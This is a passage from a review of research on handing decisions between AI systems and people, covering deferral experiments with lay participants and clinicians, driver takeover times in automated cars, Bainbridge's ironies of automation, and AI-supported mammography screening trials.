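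Some of these shared errors may be faults in the answer key. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) gave 43 people only claims about contracts that a model had judged wrongly, and warned them that the model had probably erred. Although the researchers had recruited people with legal training, the group's F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken answers, was 34.2 out of 100. One of the researchers then reviewed 29 of the cases and agreed with the participant over the reference answer in 11 of them. Correcting those answers raised the participants' score on the 29 cases from 34.9 to 79.4. The reviewer had read the participants' reasoning, which may have encouraged agreement, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

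The same problem could affect the photographs. Bondi and colleagues found only 3 wrong labels in a random sample of 400. But when a model is usually right, its answers will differ from most wrong labels, so wrong labels will be more common among its apparent mistakes than in a random sample.

It is also unclear how far the wildlife result applies to unfamiliar inputs. The model deferred photographs when its score was middling, and those are mostly ambiguous photographs. A radiologist used to the new scanner has no particular reason to make mistakes where the model does, though dense fog makes it hard for both the driver and the cameras to see.

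Nearly all participants were lay people. Two specialists who work with the Serengeti photographs also took the survey, and the note improved both their scores, although the effects of the other messages differed. A sample of two is too small to show whether expertise removes the link between human and machine errors.

### Fact-checking with a calibrated probability

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), were more favourable to showing the prediction. They asked people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers calibrated its scores so that about 70 per cent of the statements scored at 70 per cent were true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct classification and saw the right answer after each statement.

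In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. This let the researchers estimate V(x), the chance that a person is right after seeing probability x. An AI acting alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. At x = 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, while the AI alone would have been right half the time. When x was below 33 or above 69 per cent, people did worse than the AI would have done alone. The best policy is therefore to let the AI decide those statements and give people the rest.

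Whether people should see the probability depends on the shape of V. Suppose the AI rates one statement at 40 per cent and another at 60. A designer could show both figures or show 50 for each. If V is convex (curves upwards), the average of V(40) and V(60) is at least as high as V(50), so hiding the difference never helps. The estimated curve was approximately convex. This argument assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, and the researchers checked that assumption by predicting the results of a second stage.

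In that stage, 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. The table adds the AI acting alone.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Only the share of all statements that are true | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's probability for each statement | 72.3% |
| People | One of three coarse probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI | | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people | Only the share of delegated statements that are true | 74.7% |
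| The AI when confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability for each statement | 74.9% |

The predictions were within 1.6 points of these results. The largest error was for people without help, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people.

Delegating the uncertain statements to people improved on the AI alone by 1.6 points. Showing people the probability for those statements added only 0.2 points, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.44).

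When people decided every case, they gave the AI too little weight. The researchers trace this mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. In a model of how people combined the evidence, correcting their overconfidence raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI raised it by 0.1. This analysis was not part of the registered plan. An earlier study also found the reverse among radiologists, who judged their own skill well but discounted the AI.

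People also put in less effort when the AI was more confident, spending about 40 per cent less time on a statement with a probability of 100 per cent than on one with a probability of 50 per cent. But when the probability was between 25 and 75 per cent, seeing it reduced the time they spent by only about a second and did not measurably worsen their own judgement. Reduced effort is therefore mainly a problem for statements that people would never be given under the best policy.

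Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the results would change with a newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search was right on 86.4 per cent of statements. If people respond to it as they did to GPT-4o, the best policy would send them 13.9 per cent of statements instead of 45.5 per cent, and would beat the AI alone by only about 0.4 percentage points. Showing people the AI's probability and having them decide every statement would reduce accuracy to 83 per cent. Errors in the answer key again affect these figures. The researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous reference labels.

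### Why the experiments disagree about the prediction

The two results disagree less than they seem to. The fact-checkers did about 3.5 points better with the AI's probability when they decided every statement, but it made almost no difference on the uncertain ones. The wildlife participants saw only uncertain cases, and they did 2.4 points worse with the AI's prediction. This leaves unexplained why uncertain predictions hurt the wildlife participants but not the fact-checkers.

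The form of the prediction probably explains much of the difference. The fact-checkers saw a number, so they could tell that a prediction of 55 per cent was close to a guess. The wildlife participants saw only a class, so they could not tell a near-guess from a certainty. They had also practised on ten examples, nine of which the model got right, before seeing photographs on which it was right half the time. The fact-checkers got feedback after every statement, so they could learn how far to trust the number.

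The choice of photographs also made showing the prediction look more harmful than it would normally be. Based on the effects that Bondi and colleagues measured, showing the prediction alone would do neither good nor harm if the model were right on about 63 per cent of deferred photographs. At the natural rate of 57.7 per cent, it would still do slight harm, so the balanced set explains only part of the harm.

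The fact-checkers also had evidence that the AI lacked. They reported using outside sources on about 63 per cent of statements, while GPT-4o had no web access. The wildlife participants had only the photograph that the model had already processed. An independent source helps people catch a wrong prediction and makes them less likely to make the same errors as the model.

Even if the economists are right, the case for showing the prediction is weak when the input is unfamiliar. They calibrated the probability on statements from the same database, and a hospital cannot yet do the same for a new scanner. An overconfident number would mislead the radiologist much as the bare label misled the wildlife participants, so withholding the number is safer until someone has checked the model on the new scans.

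### Clinicians who learn that a model has deferred

Wrong predictions can sway trained professionals too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. The review reports that wrong suggestions later cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with only nine readers and 20 cases. False findings strongly influenced inexperienced readers of brain scans but did not change how often very experienced readers rated a scan as normal.

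Withholding the prediction should avoid this if clinicians then decide as they would have without a model. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these, and decided on treatment for each condition separately. A model scored all three conditions. For one group, the researchers replaced the model's wrong scores and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you".

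The results below cover only the conditions on which the model was mostly wrong.

| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The drop in overall accuracy from 62 to 55 per cent could be chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. All the clinicians worked without the model first, so the order may have contributed.

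The deferral message could mislead a clinician whose patient has pneumonia. If the screen rates heart failure as likely and lung disease as unlikely, but shows only the deferral message for pneumonia, the clinician might treat the heart failure and leave out the antibiotics. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may read a deferral as a sign that the condition is absent, or may give more weight to the conditions whose scores they can see. Every clinician in the deferral group had first confirmed that the message meant neither yes nor no, so defining it on an instruction page was not enough.

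This probably explains why deferral messages helped with the photographs and hurt here. There was only one question about each wildlife photograph, so the note could only mark it as hard. There were three about each patient, and clinicians could see no answer to one beside answers to the others. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the share of treatments missed was only 2 points higher under deferral than without a model, compared with 13 points higher among those who had not. Experience with such tools may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

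### What else to tell the recipient

A model can also distort the mix of cases that a person sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3 per cent of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred a tenth of all images, they passed on between 38 and 48 per cent of the images that showed a collapsed lung.

The researchers then showed 226 lay people 150 images of galaxies that a model had deferred and asked whether each galaxy was smooth, without giving feedback. People correctly classified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies when half of the galaxies were smooth, 62 per cent when nine in ten were, and 79 per cent when one in ten was. Pesenti and colleagues think that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of the same answer. In the groups with an uneven mix, people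 who switched answers were more likely to be wrong the longer the run had lasted, although the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

One proposal, which the experiment did not test, is to warn people that deferred cases may include more of one kind than another. But in mammography and airport screening, people miss more targets when targets are rare, so telling a radiologist that nearly every deferred scan is healthy could lead them to miss more of the diseased ones.

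The person who receives a case also needs a way to decline it. For example, an expert who cannot read a scan should be able to order another test. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who see AI advice are less willing to admit uncertainty, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. Showing the expert the model's prediction can therefore make them less likely to order a test that could have caught an error.

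## Experiments on drivers told to take over

A driver told to take over has to work out what is happening while the car keeps moving, whereas a clinician can read a deferred case before deciding anything. Most research on handovers is therefore about how long drivers take to respond and how much notice they need.

### From the request to stable control

*Takeover time* is the interval from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and described the sequence of events in a takeover. The car drives itself while the driver does something else, such as watching a video. When the car approaches a situation it cannot handle, it sends the request, often slowing down at the same time. The driver looks up, takes hold of the wheel, works out where the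 danger and the other vehicles are, and chooses whether to brake or steer. Takeover time ends when the driver acts on that choice. Researchers usually define this as the moment the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 per cent. The driver must then complete the manoeuvre and steady the car.

In simulators, drivers usually look at the road within about a second and have their hands on the wheel within about two. Understanding the situation takes longer because it depends on what is happening on the road. Drivers reach for the wheel the same way on an empty road as in heavy traffic, and Liang and colleagues cite two teams who found that the time drivers need to get physically ready barely changes between scenarios. But a driver who wants to change lanes has to check whether the next lane is free and how fast the car behind is approaching, and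 can't start either check until they are looking at the road again.

Sensors on the wheel and pedals detect the driver's actions but not whether the driver has understood the situation. A startled driver who wrenches the wheel passes the 2-degree threshold sooner than one who checks the mirror first, and so records a better takeover time.

### How long drivers take

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), who reanalysed the same data in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, note that no other average was above 8.7 seconds.

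Traffic affects takeovers more than conversation does. Körber and colleagues, whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, gave drivers in a simulator 7 seconds to avoid an obstacle at 120 km/h. Half of the drivers were having a hands-free conversation that simulated a phone call.

| Drivers | In conversation | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | No | 2.58 s | 3.32 s | 3.52 s |
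| Younger | Yes | 2.76 s | 3.70 s | 3.66 s |
| Older | No | 2.41 s | 3.41 s | 3.41 s |
| Older | Yes | 2.62 s | 3.25 s | 3.56 s |

Heavy traffic added 0.9 to 1.0 seconds in every row compared with light traffic. The conversation never added more than 0.4 seconds, and older drivers in medium traffic were slightly faster with the conversation than without it.

In the studies that Zhang and colleagues could compare directly, using a handheld device lengthened the average takeover time by 1.33 seconds, whereas looking at something hands-free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a request they could hear or feel than to one they could only see, although few studies tested this. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they could wait.

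### Why the average is a poor guide

Nobody can take over in much less than half a second, but a driver can easily take ten seconds or more, so the distribution of takeover times has a long tail on the slow side. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

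The slowest drivers matter a great deal when a designer chooses a time budget. The younger drivers who were talking in heavy traffic had a mean takeover time of 3.66 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.24. If their times followed a bell curve, about one in 280 would still not have responded after 7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve, which has a longer slow tail, fitted the averages from their studies better. On that curve, about one in 60 would not have responded after 7 seconds, and about four in ten would not have responded if the budget were equal to the mean.

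Many of the studies had only about 20 participants, so they could easily miss something that happens once in 60 takeovers. The published averages also leave out drivers who never responded, because those drivers have no takeover time to record, yet in some fatal crashes nobody took over. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on such extreme cases, for example a sleeping driver, and that their averages cannot show what time budget would be safe.

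### How much notice drivers need

A driver who gets 7 seconds' notice and first steers after 3.5 seconds has only 3.5 seconds left to change lanes. With less notice, drivers tend to overreact. Several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed recorded fast but dangerous responses, with severe braking or steering. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign that the request came too late.

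Drivers who have more time use some of it before they act, for example to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. Zhang and colleagues found that average takeover times were 1.35 seconds longer with large time budgets than with small ones. Ayoub and colleagues cite earlier estimates that each extra second of notice lengthens takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, which leaves most of that second for the manoeuvre.

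Experimenters commonly give drivers 7 seconds to take over, and the recommendations that Liang and colleagues list range from 5 to 15 seconds. Nine of the listed studies compared several time budgets, and six of those recommended the longest one they tried. In four of the six, the longest was 7 or 7.5 seconds. So 7 seconds may be common as much because researchers stopped testing around there as because drivers need that long.

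A request to take over can also come too early. Huang and Pitts, cited in the same review, point out that a driver may take an early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond. The driver on the motorway might look up, see an open road and go back to answering messages. In an experiment with two-stage warnings, a 9-second interval between the warnings led drivers to pay more attention to their other task. They preferred an interval of 7 seconds.

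Liang and colleagues hypothesize that the outcome follows an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows and then declining, but they have not fitted this curve to data. The evidence for the improvement is much stronger than for the decline, since short budgets make driving measurably worse. For longer budgets, the studies they cite mostly found that safety stopped improving. The decline they expect comes mainly from inefficiency and annoyance, though older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

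If the driver does need to take over, giving too much notice is probably a smaller mistake than giving too little. But earlier requests produce more false alarms, and drivers may learn to ignore the requests.

### Adapting the notice to the driver

A fixed budget has to suit both an alert driver on an empty road and a distracted one in heavy traffic. Liang and colleagues propose in their review that the car should instead calculate

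time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver's first deliberate input. One study worked backwards from the time budgets that other researchers had recommended and found an average buffer of 6.00 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Most of the recommended time budget is therefore for what the driver does after taking control.

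The same three researchers also studied the buffer in a simulator. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), 57 drivers each made nine takeovers at 100 km/h, with three levels of traffic and a memory task of varying difficulty. They always had 7 seconds to avoid a collision site ahead, and all of them avoided it. Drivers braked most gently and were most satisfied when the buffer was 5 to 6 seconds.

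This is weaker evidence for a long buffer than it seems, because every driver had the same 7 seconds, and a buffer of 5 or 6 seconds means only that the driver responded within 1 or 2. Those drivers may have been more skilful or had less traffic to deal with. The experiment cannot show how a slow driver would have performed with more notice, or whether a buffer well above 6 seconds would have been better still.

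After each takeover, drivers also said how much more or less time they would have liked. They generally wanted more than 7 seconds, and those who had taken longer to respond wanted more time. From these answers, the researchers derived a rule for how much time to give drivers. It adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. On average, the rule missed the drivers' preferred times by 13 per cent less than a fixed 7 seconds did.

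That comparison favours the rule because the rule's two buffers came from the same drivers' answers. Since drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might have matched their preferences just as well, but the researchers did not include one. The rule can also give a slower driver less time when predicted takeover times are around 3 seconds. A driver with a predicted time of 2.9 seconds gets a budget of 9.25 seconds, while one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. Nobody in the experiment drove with an adaptive budget, so its effect on safety is unknown.

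An adaptive system must also predict how long the particular driver will need to take over before it sends the request. Ayoub and colleagues describe a model that Gold and colleagues built from 753 takeovers in six simulator experiments. It accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in takeover time, with a typical error of 0.81 seconds. A 6-second buffer is long enough to cover an error of that size. But very slow drivers, who most need extra time, are rare in the data used to build such models. A camera that detects closed eyes may help them more than a better average prediction.

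The car can give the driver more warning only if it detects early enough that it will need help. At 100 km/h, 10 seconds' notice means detecting the problem almost 280 metres away. That is easy for the end of a mapped motorway, but may be impossible for unmapped roadworks beyond a bend. Slowing down gives the driver more time in both cases, but it also surprises the drivers behind.

### Simulators and real roads

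Only 5 of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers put every driver in the same emergency, which is why the effects of traffic and handheld phones are fairly well established. But a participant who knows a crash is harmless may feel little urgency. Zhang and colleagues think simulators probably show correctly which conditions slow drivers down, even if takeover times differ on the road.

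Takeover times may differ considerably. Liang and colleagues contrast the 2.72-second mean with an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers. Manufacturers usually employ test drivers to watch the road throughout, so we can infer little from the shorter average about a driver who has been answering messages.

Wang and Zhou collected a much larger sample from ordinary driving, with 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers using Level 2 systems, which require constant supervision. They excluded takeovers in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a junction, which left 6,206. The drivers had mostly taken over on their own initiative, so there was no request from which to measure a takeover time. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off,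 typically by less than a tenth of a second.

The recordings are most useful for studying what happens after the person has control. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For example, a 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres a second gives a time to collision of 4 seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it.

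When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system had switched off. This does not mean that the drivers made matters worse, because a closing gap keeps shrinking until the brakes take effect. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the closing conflicts were still unresolved after 5 seconds. These drivers were supposed to be watching the road already. A driver who has just looked up from a phone would start braking later, with less room.

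Some of the drivers may have caught silent failures. Wang and Zhou examined 749 of the more dangerous takeovers, and in 97 of them the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the system's recorded data. They could not establish the cause. A Level 3 driver who is allowed to look away would probably not notice such an error, and the system cannot request a takeover for a vehicle it has not detected.

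The recordings contain only takeovers that happened, so they cannot show how often drivers should have intervened and did not, or what would have happened if the system had stayed on. Simulator studies can measure missed interventions because the researchers know when a response was necessary, but they have seldom reproduced the hours of uneventful driving that come before a request on a real road.

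### Bainbridge's argument

Those uneventful hours are central to an argument in *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the ones they could not work out, which are often the hardest. The operator also gets little practice, because the machine does the routine work through which people acquire and keep their skill.

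The operator must also understand the current state of the process, which someone who has been controlling it all along knows far better than someone who has just stepped in. Asking the operator to watch the machine does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments, beginning with Mackworth's in the 1940s, which showed that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which need human help least often, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

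The driving experiments support the part of this argument about understanding, because drivers put their hands on the wheel quickly but then need longer to act when there is more traffic to take in. However, few of the experiments included the hardest cases. In a typical one, the driver can avoid a stationary obstacle with a single lane change, which a good automated car could often do itself. Real drivers may be left with situations that are harder to understand, such as contradictory lane markings, and would then probably need longer to take over.

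The evidence on attention is more limited. Level 2 drivers have to monitor the automation, a job Bainbridge thought people do badly. Level 3 removes that job, but the driver can then become absorbed in something else or fall asleep. In the few studies that tested it, drivers who had their eyes closed before the request took 1.19 seconds longer to respond than alert drivers with no other task. Liang and colleagues' 2025 paper cites an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues with a 5-second budget, in which fatigued drivers braked harder, chose less suitable paths and had a higher risk of crashing than alert ones. Long monotonous supervision is one cause of such fatigue, but most experiments are too short to produce it. In the 57-driver experiment, the request came only 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse the length of automated driving because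 many studies had not recorded it.

The experiments provide even less evidence about lost skill. Drivers responded a full second faster to their second takeover than to their first. This shows that practice helps, but the drivers had become familiar with the request rather than recovered a lost ability to drive. Most participants presumably still drove their own cars by hand every week. Testing Bainbridge's claim would require people who had let a car do nearly all their driving for months or years.

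The effect of practice does support her conclusion about reliable systems. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under more than one condition, so many of the recorded times came from drivers who had recently practised. A driver who has to take over only once a year is like a first-time participant every time. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in the extra second.

Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers, because new kinds of alert are likely to bring only small improvements. A car could provide some of that training by sending practice requests on quiet, straight roads, but each request would carry the same risk as a false alarm. Practice in a simulator or a parked car would avoid that risk.

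## Clinical studies of diagnostic tools that refer cases to clinicians

Most clinical tools refer a case because the model's score is too uncertain to act on, or because the score is high and the patient may be ill. Few refer a case because the input is unfamiliar. A tool that relies on the score may not refer an unfamiliar scan, because the model can be confident and wrong about it.

Most of the evidence comes from breast screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram and discuss the doubtful ones with colleagues. If they remain suspicious, they recall the woman for further tests, which usually find no cancer. Radiologists are scarce and most mammograms are normal, so screening services have a strong reason to let a model do some of the reading.

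### CoDoC and its recorded opinions

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) is an add-on that either accepts a diagnostic model's answer or sends the case to clinicians. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it for commercial models that hospitals cannot retrain (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022). It learns from the model's score for each past case, between 0 (healthy) and 1 (diseased), along with the opinion a clinician recorded at the time and the true answer, such as a biopsy result, and it never uses the image itself.

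The designers first choose a cut-off above which the model's score counts as a positive result. Below the cut-off, the model clears the patient. Sending such a patient to a clinician helps if the clinician catches a cancer and does harm if the clinician recalls a healthy woman. CoDoC therefore defers at a given score when, among past cases with that score,

weight of a missed cancer × cancers that clinicians caught > healthy women that clinicians recalled

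Suppose a missed cancer counts as much as 20 needless recalls. Among 1,000 past mammograms with scores just below the cut-off, clinicians caught 6 cancers and recalled 40 healthy women. Catching those cancers is worth 120 needless recalls, which outweighs the 40, so CoDoC defers new cases with such scores to clinicians. Among 10,000 mammograms with very low scores, clinicians caught 1 cancer and recalled 200 healthy women. That cancer is worth only 20 needless recalls, so CoDoC leaves those cases to the model. Above the cut-off, deferring to clinicians would instead spare some healthy women a recall but miss some cancers. CoDoC usually ends up sending clinicians the cases in a middle band of scores.

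Cancers are rare, so there may be only a few among the past cases at any given score. When that happens, many different bands fit the data equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the counts across neighbouring scores before comparing them. The smoothing made almost no difference when there was plenty of data, but it helped on an American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

The main test of CoDoC used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Compared with the usual two readers and arbitration, CoDoC produced 25 per cent fewer false positives at the same false-negative rate. The reduction may be slightly smaller, since the preprint reports that specificity rose from 96.1 to 96.9 per cent, which implies a fall in false positives of about a fifth. CoDoC also cut clinicians' workload by 66 per cent, from 2.1 readings per mammogram to 0.7.

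Deferral does not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial tools that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using data from Dhaka. It reduced false positives for three of them. It barely improved on the two best tools, even when the researchers allowed up to ten bands of scores and tuned it on the test cases. Those two tools were much better than the radiologists, and the tools' scores could not be used to predict which cases the radiologists would get right.

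CoDoC also worked on a new population, but only after retuning. The mammography model was less accurate on women from an American centre that had not contributed to its training data. After the researchers retuned CoDoC on several thousand local cases, it outperformed both the model and the radiologists, with 55 per cent fewer readings. They report some improvement with as few as 40 local cases. Until a hospital has cases from a new scanner to retune it, CoDoC would treat a score from that scanner like the same score from the old one.

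All of these results come from past cases. When CoDoC defers a mammogram, the researchers count the opinion already on file as the clinician's answer. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe the research as "purely theoretical".

The radiologist who gave that opinion was reading an ordinary queue, not one made up only of cases that a model had declined. In the experiments on such cases, people did far worse than their past record, and the message that came with a case changed their decisions. A radiologist with a third of the readings might instead do better, by taking more care over each one. A replay cannot show either effect, because it reuses the opinion on file.

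### Sending a cleared mammogram back for another look

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each chose case by case whether to use a viewer with AI support. The model tagged 57 per cent of mammograms as normal and identified the most suspicious 1.5 per cent. If a radiologist using the viewer judged one of these suspicious mammograms to be normal, the software displayed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The model provided no assessment of the remaining cases.

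Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other radiologist may have caught some without the alert. Nobody yet knows how many of the alerts that radiologists rejected were for cancers.

In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, the model referred cases at a later stage, after routine reading. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report on 10,889 women whose mammograms went through the usual two readers, with a third to settle disagreements. None of these readers saw the model's output. When the model flagged a woman they had cleared, two or three senior readers reviewed her case. They reviewed 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and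 found 11 cancers. Routine reading had found 106, so the reviews raised the total by about a tenth.

One German alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one Aberdeen review in 122. Thresholds explain part of the difference. The German tool alerted only on the most suspicious 1.5 per cent of mammograms, while the Aberdeen tool flagged 12 per cent of women after the readers had cleared them. The German alerts also came earlier, when they could correct one radiologist's mistake. A stricter threshold in Aberdeen would have sent 896 cases for review instead of 1,345 and found 10 of the 11 cancers, so finding the eleventh took 449 extra reviews.

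The senior readers dismissed most of the flagged cases, and 63 per cent of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds. In over half of the dismissed cases, earlier mammograms, which the model did not use, showed no notable change. Reviewing cases this quickly may have led to mistakes, but de Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three years of follow-up that would reveal any cancers the readers dismissed.

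In the German study, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women with AI support. Those figures depend heavily on a statistical correction, without which the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists read the mammograms tagged as normal in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. This left too many easy cases in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues weighted the cases to correct for this, and when they ran the same analysis on a sham intervention, they found almost no effect, which is the correct result. A simulation based on past opinions could not have predicted that radiologists would sort their work this way.

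More than half of the additional cancers in the corrected figures were ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these cancers would never have harmed the woman, so detecting more of them may lead to unnecessary treatment.

### Giving low-risk mammograms less attention

The German radiologists still read the mammograms the model had tagged as normal, but they spent a median of 16 seconds on each, versus 30 seconds on those without a tag. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. The model had wrongly tagged these 20 as normal, and the radiologists caught the cancers only because they read every case.

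Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, radiologists would have had 57 per cent less reading to do, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI. This replay has the same weakness as the CoDoC results. It assumes that radiologists would find just as many cancers in the remaining mammograms and respond to alerts in the same way.

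De Vries and colleagues simulated a more cautious rule, in which the model replaces the second reader only when its result matches the first reader's decision not to recall the woman. Combined with the extra reviews, the rule would cut the number of readings by 31 per cent if one person did each review, or 19 per cent if three did. The extra reviews alone increased the workload by 6 per cent.

Sweden's MASAI trial tested such a rule on live cases, and its evidence is stronger because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 105,915 women. In the AI group, the model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The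 radiologists could see the score from the start. For the higher-risk mammograms, they could also display the model's marks after their own reading. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
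| Recalls without cancer | 772 | 765 |

In the AI group, clinicians did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial cannot separate the effect of the referral rule from that of the scores and marks. Sending fewer mammograms to a second reader is unlikely by itself to have increased the number of cancers found, so the scores and marks probably account for most of the increase.

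Giving 90 per cent of mammograms only one reader might have let more cancers through, which should have led to more interval cancers in the AI group. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screenings or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The uncertainty range runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase, just below the 20 per cent increase that the researchers had set as their limit in advance. The rule therefore saved a great deal of reading without a large increase in missed cancers.

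The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. A later screening would presumably have found many of the additional cancers, and some might never have caused symptoms. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. England has begun a three-year trial with nearly 700,000 women to test whether AI improves early detection, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

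These results apply to mammograms like those the manufacturers used to set their thresholds. MASAI used mammography machines from a single manufacturer, so it did not test what happens when a hospital changes its scanner. Under its rule, if the model had scored a cancer too low because the image was unfamiliar, one reader would have examined the image instead of two.

### Images that the tool refuses to read

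Some tools reject an image before giving any diagnosis, which is the closest these clinical systems come to a fallback for unfamiliar inputs. The Aberdeen model did not process 1,260 examinations, about one in ten, because they fell outside its intended use, and the software in MASAI failed to process 342. Both screening services read these women's mammograms as usual, so the women lost only the possible benefit of AI. An IT error in Aberdeen also kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the model, and the screening service read those as usual too.

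Such checks may not detect a scanner that has changed in ways the model is sensitive to. Aberdeen paused changes to its mammography machines during the study because earlier work had suggested that such changes could affect the model. Even so, the model recommended recalling 14.6 per cent of women, up from 13.0 per cent in an earlier study at the same site. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or a software update to the machines before the study began could explain the increase. The manufacturer had recommended recalibrating the model first, but the service lacked the time and the necessary approvals.

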